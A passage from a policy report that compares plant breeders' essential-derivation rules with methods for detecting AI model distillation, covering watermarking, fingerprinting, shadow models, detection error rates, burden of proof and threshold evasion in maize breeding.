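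The team trained 19 new students on mathematics and 19 on conversation, using the same three teachers as Rawat's group. SCOUT detected 18 of the mathematics students and 15 of the conversation students. It made no false detections when the team removed the real teacher, even with a threshold set without that teacher's students. But with such a threshold, only 58 of 76 decisions on individual sets of mathematics questions were correct.

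Jang and colleagues also ran the reference-model test on their new students, and it did worse than in the original study. It detected 11 of the 19 mathematics students and made 10 false detections for unfamiliar teachers, twice as many as Rawat's group had found. It was also weak on conversation questions when the models had learned mathematics. Jang and colleagues developed a competing method, but their new students were a fair test of whether the earlier results would hold elsewhere.

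In practice, models usually go through more training after distillation, so the team tested 12 public models that other groups had made by further training two of DeepSeek's distilled students. SCOUT correctly picked R1 as the teacher from ten candidates for all 12, using either mathematical or conversational questions. 100 mathematics questions were enough to get all 12 right, and five were enough to get about 11 right on average.

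The reference-model test also got all 12 right on mathematics when the team used the original Qwen models as references. But when the team used DeepSeek's students as references, which had already learned from R1, the test identified R1 for only three of the 12. These references already contained most of R1's influence, so subtracting them removed the evidence. An investigator comparing two successive versions of a product could make the same mistake if the developer had distilled the teacher before releasing either version.

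SCOUT can identify a teacher only if the tester has included it in the pool of candidates. It also becomes much less precise when the pool contains models closely related to the teacher, such as successive releases of one model, because their writing is similar. A provider might then be able to show that a student learned from its family of models without showing which one. Jang and colleagues say that results like theirs should not count as conclusive evidence of how a developer trained a model, and that a failure to detect a teacher doesn't prove that nobody used it.

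### Training known examples for comparison

A tester can also train shadow models, some distilled from the suspected teacher and some not. The tester then checks which group the model being tested resembles. This is similar to simulating the offspring of a known maize cross.

In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B as the base for every other model. They trained 50 shadow models on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers to the same questions. Each model learned from a random half of 500 questions. The suspect models, trained separately, also learned from either the teacher or the reference answers.

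The researchers then measured how well every model predicted the teacher's reasoning on each question. One measure was the average log-probability each model assigned to the teacher's tokens. Another was how often the model's most likely next token matched the teacher's, which can be computed without the probabilities.

A single question says very little. Suppose that on one question the distilled shadow models have an average log-probability of −0.8 and the independent ones −1.1, both with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the suspect's figure is −0.9. If the values in each group follow a bell curve, the evidence for distillation is the log of the ratio between the two curves' heights at −0.9:

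[(−0.9 + 1.1)² − (−0.9 + 0.8)²] / (2 × 0.2²) = 0.375

The suspect's result is therefore about one and a half times as likely for a distilled model as for an independent one. In the experiment, single questions hardly separated the two groups, but adding up the evidence from all 500 questions separated them completely.

To get a *p*-value, the tester counts how many independent shadow models have a total at least as high as the suspect's, adds one, and divides by the number of independent shadow models plus one. If none of the 50 scores as high, the *p*-value is 1/51, or just under 0.02. The test detected every distilled suspect at the 0.02 significance level and cleared every independent one. Fifty models can't give a *p*-value below 1/51, so stronger evidence would need more of them, with 999 needed to reach 0.001.

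Training a thousand three-billion-parameter models is feasible for a large company, but training even 50 that resemble a leading model could cost far more than the dispute is worth. Chen and Du also assume that the tester knows questions the suspect model was trained on, because the provider has found the distiller's queries in its account logs. They further assume that the suspect model's developer used the same training procedure as the tester, but a real developer would keep both the questions and the procedure secret.

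The independent models are also a weak comparison group because they learned from reference answers, not from another model's reasoning. A student of some other reasoning model might predict this teacher's traces unusually well too, and the experiment doesn't show whether the test would wrongly flag it. A provider preparing a case should include students of several rival teachers among its shadow models.

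### Planting a signal in the teacher's outputs

All these tests look for similarities that arose by accident, so the tester has to work out how much similarity to expect without distillation. A provider can avoid much of that problem by planting a signal, called a watermark, in the teacher's outputs.

A common watermark design uses a secret key and the previous two tokens to select a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list, each time the teacher generates a token. The teacher slightly raises the probability of every green token. The list changes with the preceding tokens, so readers don't see the same words favoured throughout, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. A student trained on enough of this text learns a weaker version of the same bias. Researchers call a watermark radioactive if it carries over to a student in this way.

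To test a suspect, the owner gives it many passages to continue and finds the share of next tokens that are green. An independent model should choose them half the time on average. If the share is *g* across *n* passages that end in different pairs of tokens, Xu and colleagues show that the probability of a result at least this high from an independent model is no more than:

*p* = e<sup>−2*n*(*g* − 0.5)²</sup>

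If 52 percent of the tokens are green across 1,000 passages, *p* is about 0.45, which is no evidence of distillation. The same share across 10,000 passages gives a *p* of about 0.0003.

The random key controls the false positive rate. A model that never learned from the marked text is no more likely to favour one random half of the vocabulary than the other, even if it solves the same problems as the teacher in nearly the same words. The owner therefore doesn't need to know how similar independent models usually are, which is the hardest thing to establish when testing plants and in the other tests of models. Xu and colleagues checked the formula on 100 students trained on unmarked text, and the false positive rate never exceeded the formula's limit.

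The owner must add a watermark before anyone collects the answers, so watermarking can't help with models distilled from older, unmarked text. This is becoming less of a problem for Anthropic, which has watermarked the text of new Claude models since August 2026, according to *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026).

### Fingerprints designed to survive training

Strengthening a watermark makes it more likely to reach the student but worsens the teacher's answers. Antidistillation fingerprinting, which Xu and colleagues published in February 2026, is designed to get more of the signal into the student for the same loss of quality. An ordinary watermark raises the score of every green token by the same amount, including words that would hardly ever fit. The fingerprint concentrates on green tokens that a student is likely to learn to use.

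It estimates these with a small proxy model, as antidistillation sampling does. If a token has probability *q* under the proxy, and the green tokens together have probability *L*, the adjustment is *q*(1 − *L*) for a green token and −*qL* for any other. Suppose the green tokens are "so" and "hence", and the proxy gives "so" 50 percent, "hence" 20 percent and "thus" 30 percent. Then *L* is 0.7, and the adjustments are +0.15 for "so", +0.06 for "hence" and −0.21 for "thus". The teacher multiplies the adjustments by a chosen strength and adds the results to its token scores.

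The team compared the two methods using 100 student models trained on marked mathematics solutions and 100 trained on unmarked ones. In the most realistic version, the tester saw only the student's text, didn't have its training data and had used a different kind of model as the proxy. The fingerprint detected 55 percent of the marked students with no false positives, compared with 24 percent for an ordinary green-list watermark.

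The 55 percent figure is the share of marked students with stronger results than every unmarked student, so the researchers in effect chose the threshold after seeing the results. With only 100 unmarked students, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 3 percent even though the test produced no false positives.

Both methods made the teacher considerably less accurate for customers. The fingerprinted teacher solved 67 percent of the problems and the watermarked one 66 percent. With weaker settings of either method, the teacher solved about 80 percent, so the stronger settings lowered accuracy by at least 13 percentage points. The team suggests that providers would fingerprint only the responses to requests that looked like distillation. The signal weakened as the marked share of the training data fell, so selective fingerprinting works best if the provider spots most of the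 distiller's accounts.

Other watermarks do less harm because they leave the teacher's probabilities unchanged and use the key only to decide which token it draws. *TextSeal* (2026) tested one such design and found that student models improved by 10 to 15 percent on school mathematics after training on watermarked reasoning, about as much as with unmarked text. This kind of watermark can help a provider prove that distillation took place, but it won't make distillation less useful.

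### Finding a faint watermark in a student

When a model is closed, a provider may have only its text to search for a watermark. The existing method counts tokens that the watermark favours, but it can count only those that follow a sequence seen in the teacher's marked text. Matching sequences are less common when the watermark depends on the three preceding tokens than when it depends on one, so the signal is harder to find.

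Chang and colleagues look for the watermark's effect on training instead. For any piece of text, a program can calculate a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust a model's parameters to make that text more probable. Their test uses gradients as follows:

1. The owner has the teacher answer the same 512 questions under its real key and under 999 decoy keys that it never used for customers.
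2. It calculates the average gradient for each key's answers, using a small model called a probe.
3. It does the same with the suspect's answers to other questions.
4. It removes the patterns that also appear in text from 43 models that never saw the watermark, since these mostly reflect the subject and ordinary language.
5. It ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their gradients match the suspect's.

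If the suspect model never learned from the watermarked text, the real key is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. Ranking first therefore gives a *p*-value of 0.001.

The researchers distilled 1,200 student models for each version of the watermark, 50 from each of 24 base models with up to 8.2 billion parameters. All the students learned mathematics from the same 14-billion-parameter teacher. The table gives the percentage of students that each test detected.

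| *p*-value threshold | One-token watermark: gradients | One-token watermark: counting | Three-token watermark: gradients | Three-token watermark: counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92 | 71 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 86 | 52 | 65 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 79 | 29 | 45 | 1.3 |

Most of the student models that the gradient test missed had also learned little mathematics. But students trained from one base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, solved 87 percent of school mathematics problems, and the test detected only 24 percent of those students at the strictest threshold with the three-token watermark.

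The false positive rate is right on average over randomly chosen keys, but a provider uses only one key. The team checked all 1,000 keys against the 43 unmarked models at three settings each. At a threshold that should give 5 percent false positives, the typical key gave 4.3 percent and the worst about 26 percent. Some of that spread is chance. In a sample this small, we would expect even a fair set of keys to include one with a rate of around 10 percent or more. It would still be sensible for a provider to test its key on independent models before relying on it.

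The result also depends on the subject of the questions. With a three-token watermark and a 0.01 threshold, the test detected 83 percent of a group of 100 student models when the questions came from the dataset they had trained on. It detected 38 percent with another set of competition mathematics questions, 4 percent with programming questions and 1 percent with general conversation. A provider therefore has to guess which ability the distiller wanted, and a negative result in one subject doesn't rule out distillation in others.

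Detection also depends on the share of training answers that carry the watermark. When that share was 10 percent or less, the test did no better than chance, while at 75 percent it detected more than 90 percent of the student models. This gives some protection to a developer that unknowingly collects a few watermarked answers from the web, but the test could also miss a developer that deliberately trained on a modest number of them alongside other data.

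Preparing the 1,000 keys took about 450 hours on one graphics processor, and testing each suspect model then took less than two hours. That is a small amount of computing for a large AI company, and much less than it would need to train shadow models on the scale of a commercial product.

A distiller can also train a student model using only the scores that the teacher gives the student's answers, without collecting any of the teacher's text. A text watermark doesn't work here, because the scores contain no text. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes how to mark the scores themselves, so that the student learns recognisable habits in how it sets out answers and approaches problems.

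### Results of the main tests

These studies used different students, thresholds and definitions of a negative case, so the rates are not directly comparable.

| Method | Access needed | Detection rate | False positive rate | Conditions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Token probabilities from the suspect and an earlier version; teacher's full reasoning | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 for unfamiliar students; 5 of 19 for unfamiliar teachers | Small mathematics students of three teachers |
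| Reference model, with a threshold set for the teacher | Same, plus other known students of the teacher | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 | Real students of DeepSeek-R1 |
| Sentence structure (SCOUT) | Text from the suspect and candidate teachers | 18 of 19 in mathematics; 15 of 19 in conversation | 0 of 19 in each | Small students of three teachers |
| Shadow models | Questions the suspect trained on; teacher's reasoning; suspect's token probabilities or most likely tokens | 100% | About 2% | One teacher and one base model, with 50 shadow models of each kind |
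| Antidistillation fingerprinting | Secret key; suspect's text | 55% | 0 of 100 | Mathematics, with the teacher's accuracy reduced to 67% |
| Ordinary green-list watermark | Secret key; suspect's text | 24% | 0 of 100 | Mathematics, with the teacher's accuracy reduced to 66% |
| Watermark, by comparing gradients | Secret key; watermarked teacher; suspect's text | 45% | 0.1% on average over keys | 1,200 mathematics students; three-token watermark |
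| Watermark, by counting tokens | Secret key; watermarked teacher; suspect's text | 1.3% | 0.1% by calculation | The same 1,200 students |

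## Setting a threshold and deciding who must prove what

Tests for derivation and for distillation both flag some independently developed products and miss some copied ones. Plant breeders deal with this by using a test result to decide who has to prove what, rather than to settle the case. Once two varieties are similar enough, the burden of proof on derivation shifts to the second breeder, who has to show an independent breeding history.

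Suppose a laboratory finds a maize line 93 percent similar to a competitor's protected line, just over the threshold for that crop. The accused line's breeder has notebooks that record an ordinary cross between two other lines eleven years ago and the plants kept each season since. The laboratory tests both parents and finds that together they account for the accused line's DNA. The similarity came from convergent breeding, so the claim fails. If the notebooks instead record four backcrosses to the protected line, they prove the accuser's claim. If there are no notebooks, the accuser will probably win without learning how the breeder developed the line.

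The burden of proof shifts to the accused breeder because only that breeder knows how the variety was bred. ISF (2013), a presentation by the International Seed Federation, explains why an accuser struggles to assemble even an initial case. Field comparisons are slow and expensive, and they often fail to show how closely plants are related. Breeders also keep their pedigree notes confidential, and nobody can examine a competitor's secret parent lines.

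### Three versions of the procedure

UPOV's guidance is the loosest. It leaves the holder of the right in the initial variety to establish essential derivation, and the holder may start with evidence of DNA similarity or matching essential characteristics. "In some situations", this evidence might be enough to require the other breeder to prove that their variety is not essentially derived. UPOV doesn't specify the situations or give a similarity threshold, and it notes that the treaty assigns plant variety offices no role in this.

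The International Seed Federation (ISF) set numerical thresholds for maize in 2014. At the lower of the two, the burden of proof shifts, and the assessor should also consider breeding records, the plants' characteristics and combining ability (how well a line performs as a parent of hybrids). The accused breeder can answer the claim even above the upper threshold. Crossing a threshold has a milder effect for lettuce, oilseed rape and cotton, where ISF describes it as a trigger for discussions between the two companies, which go to arbitration or court only if they can't settle.

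China's rules of July 2026, translated by FAS China, set out an official procedure for shifting the burden of proof. The rights holder submits proof of its right, evidence that the other variety is on sale, and a test report from a qualified institution. If the similarity reaches the threshold, the authority must find the other variety essentially derived unless its breeder objects and proves otherwise.

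| | UPOV guidance (2023) | Seed federation, maize (2014) | China (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts | Holder of the right in the initial variety | The same | The same |
| What shifts the burden | Evidence of predominant derivation or of matching essential characteristics, in some situations | 91 percent similarity on the agreed markers | Similarity at or above the official threshold for the crop and marker |
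| Effect of a lower score | Not stated | Not stated | Not essentially derived |
| What the accused can use in reply | Breeding history | Breeding records, combining ability, plant characteristics | Breeding methods, breeding process, pedigree |
| Who decides | Left to national law | The two breeders, then arbitrators | Agriculture authority, arbitrators or a court |

The European seed industry wants courts to follow the same order. According to Seed World, the rights holder would first raise a suspicion by showing a certain degree of genetic similarity, and the burden of proof would then shift to the other party. The Tel Aviv court followed this order in the gypsophila case.

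*Update from ISF on implementation of the EDV concept* (Csörgő, 2024) reported that no case had reached formal dispute resolution in the year since UPOV's new guidance, though at least one pair of breeders was in discussions. The seed federation had revised its arbitration rules in May 2024. Csörgő said the guidance might affect contract negotiations and companies' breeding strategies, and help breeders settle matters without a formal dispute.

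### What a score below the threshold means

A low score has the most definite effect in China, where the authority must then find that the variety is not essentially derived. ISF describes scores below the lower threshold as a green zone with "no evidence of predominant derivation", which does not rule out predominant derivation. On its maize slide, however, ISF shortens the phrase to "no predominant derivation".

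This gives breeders certainty. A company can test a new rice against a protected one before launching it, and if the new rice scores below the threshold on the relevant markers, the company can invest in seed production without fearing a claim. But the test will miss some derived varieties, as Pang's proposed threshold would have missed four of Pang's 13 wheats. Pang used different markers from the official ones, so the official test might miss more or fewer.

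The 90 percent threshold can also conflict with another rule in the same guidelines, which says an authority may generally treat any variety with a single parent as essentially derived. One of Pang's wheats came from an unusual plant within the original variety and scored 88.2 percent. If it got the same score on the official markers, it would be essentially derived under the single-parent rule but independent under the threshold, and the guidelines don't resolve the conflict.

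The Chinese rules are strict for varieties above the threshold. A breeder who proves an ordinary cross should still win, because the rules define derivation as the use of methods likely to produce essentially derived varieties, such as mutation or repeated backcrossing. But the DNA route does not separately check essential characteristics. The mandarin Tang Gold, a mutant, was ruled not essentially derived in Britain because it lacked two of the original's characteristics. A similar mutant would probably lose in China if the rules covered its crop.

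### Foreign companies' worries about China

FAS China reports that the rules, unlike those of other countries, seem to place the burden of proof on the original rights holder rather than the newcomer. Some international seed companies fear that this, combined with the emphasis on standards developed in China, could put them at a disadvantage against Chinese competitors.

The worry about the burden of proof looks overstated. China's guidelines give the rights holder the "primary burden", but that burden shifts once the evidence meets the threshold, and the holder also has to start the process under UPOV's guidance and the seed federation's rules. The main difference in China is that a holder whose DNA evidence doesn't meet the threshold has little left to argue.

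The companies have better reason to worry about the standards. Every threshold depends on a Chinese marker standard, so a foreign breeder can't simply submit results from the federation's markers. Companies also had only a week to comment on the draft, from 20 to 27 March, according to FAS China's *China Releases Draft Guidelines and Thresholds* (2026). The ministry left the thresholds unchanged. The system is about four months old, so it is too early to tell whether foreign companies lose more often.

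Chinese courts already expect defendants in ordinary infringement cases to offer more than a denial. In a maize case summarised in CMS's *China’s Supreme People’s Court publishes typical cases on judicial protection*, the rights holder had shown that the suspect variety shared the characteristics of its own. The defendant could not rebut this just by claiming to sell a different authorised variety. A breeder accused of essential derivation will probably need documents too. Seed World's *China EDV System Begins With First 10 Crops* (2026) advises European companies that parentage and breeding records may now matter more in China.

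### The danger of a low threshold

European seed companies support shifting the burden of proof but don't want it to shift too easily. Euroseeds' *Concept of essentially derived variety (EDV)* (2024) warns that low thresholds would lead to more unjustified lawsuits. An innocent breeder could still win, but only after spending time and money on a defence. Some breeders would therefore avoid competitors' varieties altogether, which would shrink the breeder's exemption in practice.

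Euroseeds considers a variety essentially derived only after two or more backcrosses. In the maize figures from Bohn and colleagues, a similarity threshold of 0.75 flagged 92 percent of flint lines with only one backcross. Under that threshold, nearly all the breeders of those lines would have to defend themselves in court for doing something that Euroseeds' standard allows.

AI developers could react in the same way. A university might decide not to use a model's answers to build a crop-disease assistant, even if the law allows it, because a weak test could force the university to defend itself against a large company.

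### What a flag is worth when few models are distilled

Even a test with good error rates can accuse many innocent developers, depending on how many of the tested models are distilled. If *d* is the share that are distilled, *T* the detection rate and *F* the false positive rate, the probability that a flagged model really is distilled is:

*dT* / (*dT* + (1 − *d*)*F*)

Suppose a regulator audits 200 models, of which 20 are distilled. The table applies four pairs of error rates that Chang and colleagues measured with their gradient test for a three-token watermark. The 96 percent detection rate is for student models built on one base model and distilled from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The other three are for student models built on 24 base models and distilled from a DeepSeek model.

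| Detection rate and false positive rate | If 20 of 200 are distilled: distilled models flagged | Independent models flagged | Flags that are correct | If 2 of 200 are distilled: distilled models flagged | Independent models flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% and 5% (GPT-OSS teacher) | 19.2 | 9.0 | 68% | 1.9 | 9.9 | 16% |
| 80% and 5% (DeepSeek teacher) | 16.0 | 9.0 | 64% | 1.6 | 9.9 | 14% |
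| 65% and 1% (DeepSeek teacher) | 13.0 | 1.8 | 88% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 40% |
| 45% and 0.1% (DeepSeek teacher) | 9.0 | 0.2 | 98% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% |

If 20 models are distilled, the test with 96 percent detection catches about 19 and wrongly flags nine others. The test with 45 percent detection catches nine and wrongly flags almost none. These results come from different settings, so the stricter threshold explains only part of the drop in detection. When DeepSeek is the teacher in both cases, lowering the false positive rate from 5 percent to 0.1 percent cuts detection from 80 to 45 percent.

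If only two of the 200 models are distilled, the 96 percent test flags about five models that weren't distilled for every one that was. The test's error rates are the same, but there are far fewer distilled models to find. When the strict test flags a model, it is still right about four times in five, though it has slightly less than an even chance of catching any given distilled model.

These figures are probably optimistic, because detection falls when the training set contains unmarked answers or the tester picks the wrong subject. The false positive rate also varies by key. With the worst key in the study, the 5 percent test would flag about 47 of the 180 independent models.

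Several providers may also accuse the same popular model. If ten providers each test an innocent model at a 5 percent threshold and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags it is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 percent. At a 0.1 percent threshold, the chance is about 1 percent.

### Matching the threshold to its consequences

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens to a flagged developer. If a flag leads only to a confidential letter with questions, nine unnecessary letters are a nuisance. If the developer must open its training records or stop selling the model, flagging nine innocent companies to catch 19 guilty ones is hard to defend.

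Maize breeders' two thresholds suggest a compromise. A result at the 5 percent level could lead to private questions and a second test, and only a result at the 0.1 percent level would shift the burden of proof. The second test should use a different method where possible, because rerunning the first with the same key could repeat its mistake.

Investigators can also make flags more reliable by testing only models whose developers queried the provider's model heavily. Suppose the provider's account records narrow the 200 models to 40, and all 20 distilled models are among them. The 96 percent test would then flag about 19 distilled models and one independent one, so about 95 percent of its flags would be correct. Query records and model tests are therefore much more useful together than either is alone.

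A legal threshold should start from the false positive rate the public is willing to accept. Rawat and colleagues instead chose the thresholds that performed best on their calibration cases, half of which included the real teacher among the candidates. Those thresholds are reasonable for comparing methods but would be too low for an audit in which one model in a hundred is distilled. Heckenberger's approach with maize, which fixes the false positive rate at 5 percent and accepts the resulting detection rate, suits a court better.

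Rawat and colleagues test whether a candidate teacher's lead exceeds a threshold above zero. They do this because, with about 200 questions, even a negligible lead can be statistically significant, including for models that were never distilled. They also correct for the number of candidates, because the best of ten will lead by more through luck than the best of two.

### Reference samples, markers and laboratories

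Plant breeders can rely on a threshold because they have developed materials and procedures to support it. The International Seed Federation advises keeping the maize lines that define its thresholds in long-term storage, so that researchers can recalibrate the thresholds when markers change. It also reviews them every five years.

Models need similar storage. Providers replace them often, and the gradient test can't be run once the provider has deleted the teacher, because it needs new answers from the teacher under a thousand keys. Someone should also keep a copy of the suspect model as first released, since its developer may change it after an accusation. An independent body could hold both models, or each company could keep its own files and deposit a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the files so that any later change to them can be detected.

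The watermark key needs a dated deposit too. Chang and colleagues rank the provider's key against 999 decoys, and one of the 1,000 keys always ranks first. A provider that could name its key after the ranking could choose the top one and report a *p*-value of 0.001 against any model. Requiring the provider to lodge its key with a third party before selling the marked answers prevents this.

Breeders also share their markers. Nelson says that everyone should have access to the marker panel, the calculation method, quality-control guidelines and control varieties, and that breeders should try a threshold in their own programmes before agreeing to it. Researchers can likewise publish the questions and code for tests of writing style, so an accused developer can repeat them. But a watermark key has to stay secret, because someone who knew it could find the marked patterns and remove them. A developer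 therefore can't test its own model for the watermark before release, as a careful breeder can test a new variety, or check the result of someone else's test, so it has to trust whoever runs it.

China addresses this problem of trust by banning seed-testing laboratories from breeding plants. The ministry has recommended 28 testing organisations, according to Seed World. The seed federation applies similar principles to arbitration. Seed World reports that each side appoints one arbitrator, and that all arbitrators must sign a code of ethics and disclose conflicts of interest. A party can use these disclosures to challenge an arbitrator.

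Distillation testing has nothing this developed yet. The gradient test comes from researchers at Meta, which makes its own models, and one of the researchers on the reference-model test works at OpenAI. That doesn't make their results wrong, but under a rule like China's neither company could test a competitor's model. Chang and colleagues allow for an authorised third party to run their test. That third party could also work blind. The seed federation's studies replace the names of varieties and companies with code numbers. Similarly, a tester could receive the suspect model's answers mixed with those of independent models, all labelled only by code.

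### Known cases for calibration

To set the maize thresholds, American and French seed associations and German researchers studied which similarity scores ordinary breeding produces. They used American lines with known pedigrees, ranging from unrelated to 99 percent similar. They also used computer simulations and European lines whose performance was known but whose pedigrees were largely unknown.

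Researchers can easily produce distilled models, but they have trouble finding models they can be sure are independent, because so many have learned from one another. Rawat and colleagues chose some teachers and students from different American companies, reasoning that legal constraints limit distillation between them. Musk's testimony about xAI suggests that these constraints don't always prevent it. Rawat and colleagues also used Alibaba's Qwen models, and acknowledge that earlier distillation is harder to rule out for those.

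Watermarks make calibration easier because a model finished before a provider began marking its answers can't have learned the mark. Every older model is therefore a known innocent case, though it may not resemble the models under suspicion. A tester can also train its own control models. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a watermark meant to identify text from stolen model weights. The researchers trained students on text from two marked teachers, and control students on text from the same models without the mark. The test flagged 79.2 and 81.1 percent of the marked students' texts, and 1.4 and 1.3 percent of the control students' texts, slightly above the intended 1 percent. The researchers recommend setting the threshold with such control students included. The excess was small, but a court would want to know about it before relying on a 1 percent error rate.

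### Training records as breeding records

An accused AI developer would answer with its training records. These could include a list of datasets with their sources and dates, the programs that generated or filtered them, logs and bills for any models it queried, and copies of its own model saved at successive stages of training.

A neutral expert could compare the developer's training data with the provider's stored answers, so that neither company saw the other's files. Matching passages would be good evidence that the developer used those answers. A lack of matches would be weaker evidence of innocence, because the developer might have reworded the answers or withheld some files.

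A breeder can defend a variety by naming its two parents, but no developer can vouch for every sentence in trillions of words of web text, some of which other models generated. It would be fairer to ask the developer to explain where the disputed ability came from. A good answer might resemble DeepSeek's account of how R1-Zero improved at mathematics without being given worked solutions. If the developer had saved copies of the model from before and after the relevant stage of training, an expert could check the explanation directly.

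The saved models also help show how much of the student's value came from the teacher. A DNA score measures how much of the initial variety the new one shares, so it bears directly on predominant derivation. A watermark test can show that a developer trained on a teacher's answers, but not that those answers supplied most of the student's value. Under a rule based on function, the accuser would have to prove this contribution too, which it can't do without the student's starting model. Once a strict test has established use, it therefore makes sense to require the developer to show how its model performed before and after the disputed training.

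### The secrets in the records

Training records are among the most valuable things an AI company owns. A pedigree tells a rival breeder which parents to cross, but the rival still needs seed of those parents. A rival AI company that learned how a developer chose its data and designed its training could start using the method the same week. If a 5 percent test could force a company to disclose its training records, competitors would have a reason to accuse it just to read them.

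American courts can limit such documents to outside lawyers and independent experts. A rule could reduce the exposure further by requiring the developer to disclose only the data for the disputed ability at first, and more only if that data failed to explain the ability. It could also discourage speculative claims by making an accuser pay the developer's costs when the records clear the model.

Developers also need to know in advance which records to keep and for how long. Holden's missing seed and poor records counted against it in court, but a university group that deleted old training files to save disk space may have done nothing wrong. The burden of proof should shift only for models trained after a record-keeping rule takes effect, and small developers should have a simpler version of that rule.

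### Records held abroad

An American court can order a developer within its jurisdiction to produce records, and may draw an unfavourable conclusion if the developer refuses. A company with no business in the United States can ignore the order. A Chinese company may also be unable to obey it, because China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires official approval before organisations give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies.

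Shifting the burden partly avoids this problem, since nobody has to force the developer to produce records. If it doesn't produce them, it loses, as a breeder would under China's own seed rules. But an innocent developer might lose because its government had forbidden it to answer. The test result would then be the only evidence against it, and such developers would wrongly lose at the test's false positive rate.

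An inspector acceptable to both governments could examine the records in China and report only a conclusion, but finding one would be difficult. A Chinese developer could object to tests designed in American companies' laboratories for much the same reason that foreign seed companies distrust China's marker standards. Without an inspector, a regulator should at least require the strictest test and supporting account records before treating a developer's silence as an admission. H.R. 8283 sets no standard of proof, so American officials could decide for themselves how to interpret a company's silence.

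## How derivation is hidden and how well the tests hold up

Most error rates for DNA and distillation tests were measured on plants and models whose makers weren't trying to evade detection. A copier who knows how a test works may be harder to catch. In plants, methods of evasion range from relabeling a variety to breeding for years to lower its similarity score.

### Selling a variety under another name

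Before breeders had legal rights in their varieties, a seed seller could multiply atypical plants from a competitor's variety and sell the seed under a new name. According to Smith's *The Future of Essentially Derived Variety (EDV) Status* (2021), the most notorious early example is the nineteenth-century pea Telephone, which came from an atypical plant of the variety Telegraph. Breeders responded with specially labelled bags, contracts with seed growers and lavish catalogues. These gave customers a reason to buy from the original breeder but didn't stop anyone else from multiplying the seed.

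A DNA test can now easily detect a variety that has only been renamed, and the ordinary plant variety right already covers this case. The breeder mainly has to notice the suspect variety and pay for the test.

Unchallenged near-copies may have discouraged breeders from developing new button mushrooms. A producer can grow a fertile new strain from a single spore of an existing cultivar, and the strain will closely resemble the original. *Developments in breeding of Agaricus bisporus var. bisporus* reports that the industry did this for decades and sold the results under different names. Breeding a truly new mushroom takes a long time and a large investment, and the near-copies could outsell it. The review gives this as one reason breeders produced so few truly different cultivars in 30 years. This is some of the most direct evidence that copying discourages breeding, though it doesn't separate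 the effect of copying from the difficulty of breeding mushrooms.

### Changes that make a copy distinct

A cosmetic change lets a copier register a variety as new. Janis and Smith describe how this could work in maize. A breeder finds an unprotected line whose silks, the threads at the tip of the ear, differ in length from a protected line's. The breeder crosses the two, then crosses the offspring back to the protected line until they match it in everything except silk length. Farmers don't care about the silks, but the difference makes the new line distinct.

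An online textbook from Iowa State University says moving a gene into an established variety this way usually takes five to eight backcrosses. If the breeder uses DNA markers to pick the plants closest to the protected line in each generation, about three can be enough.

The essential derivation rule deals with this trick fairly well, because a line with so many backcrosses will normally be far above any similarity threshold. Krieger argues in Seed World that examiners should stop such copies earlier by refusing to accept trivial differences as grounds for distinctness. The ordinary right would then cover the copy, and nobody would have to prove how its breeder made it. Smith points to GAIA, an existing computer program that gives some characteristics more weight than others when examiners assess distinctness. If silk length had a low weight, the copied maize line might never qualify as a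 separate variety.

### Staying below a known threshold

Once a similarity threshold is public, a copier can aim just below it. Smith warns that clear thresholds give breeders a perverse incentive to develop lines that keep all the original's desirable performance but differ enough in their DNA to avoid a claim. Smith gives no example, and a successful evasion would be hard to find.

Staying below a similarity threshold may require fewer backcrosses, not more, because each one brings the new line closer to the original. Suppose a breeder crosses a protected maize line with another that matches it at 60 percent of the markers. After one backcross, the offspring average 90 percent similarity, so more than half of them will probably fall below the 91 percent threshold by chance. After two backcrosses, the average is 95 percent. The lines then get an average of 87.5 percent of their genome from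 the protected line, and a line must get less than 77.5 percent to score below the threshold. If these shares follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, about 2.3 percent of the lines will do so, or 11 or 12 out of every 500.

The breeder then has to find a plant that still performs like the original, which mainly adds the cost of more plants, DNA tests and field trials. These costs depend on what made the original valuable. If the value came from resistance to one disease, controlled by one gene, the breeder can keep that gene and discard DNA elsewhere. But yield and drought tolerance depend on many genes with small effects, most of which breeders haven't identified. A breeder who discards an extra tenth of the genome can't know which of these genes are in it.

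Ordinary selection also changes how much a variety inherits from each parent. *A large-scale pedigree resource of wheat reveals evidence for adaptation and selection* compared wheat varieties with simulations of random inheritance. Most varieties had inherited far more unequal shares from their two parents than the simulations predicted, probably because breeders had kept the plants with the most useful genes. A low score for a backcrossed line is therefore not evidence that anyone tried to avoid the threshold.

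Aiming for a low similarity score isn't always wrong. Maize breeders use agreed zones of genetic distance to keep clear of competitors' material, and a breeder who really replaces a quarter of a competitor's genome has arguably complied with the rule. The abuse is changing the DNA mainly at the sites the test measures. In a 2003 maize study cited by Janis and Smith, Heckenberger and others warned that breeders might "select for genetic diversity at some SSR markers" while staying closely related to the original elsewhere. They recommended combining two types of marker, so that a line bred to differ on one would still look similar on the other.

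Dense, evenly spaced markers also make it harder to change the tested positions without changing much of the genome. Someone would have to change at least 277 of the 3,072 markers on the seed industry's current panel to bring an exact copy of a maize line below 91 percent similarity. The methods Smith describes can insert or edit ten or more genes at once, so editing alone is not nearly enough. A laboratory using different markers would also find the edited copy almost identical to the original.

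Authorities could lower the thresholds to leave copiers less room, but the rule would then cover more ordinary breeding. Yan and colleagues warn that protecting the original lines too broadly would seriously obstruct maize breeding, because modern breeders keep reusing a few founder lines. They see some merit in an earlier proposal to raise the threshold to 90 percent or more and limit the first breeder's rights over derived lines to five years.

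### Gene editing and cheap genotyping

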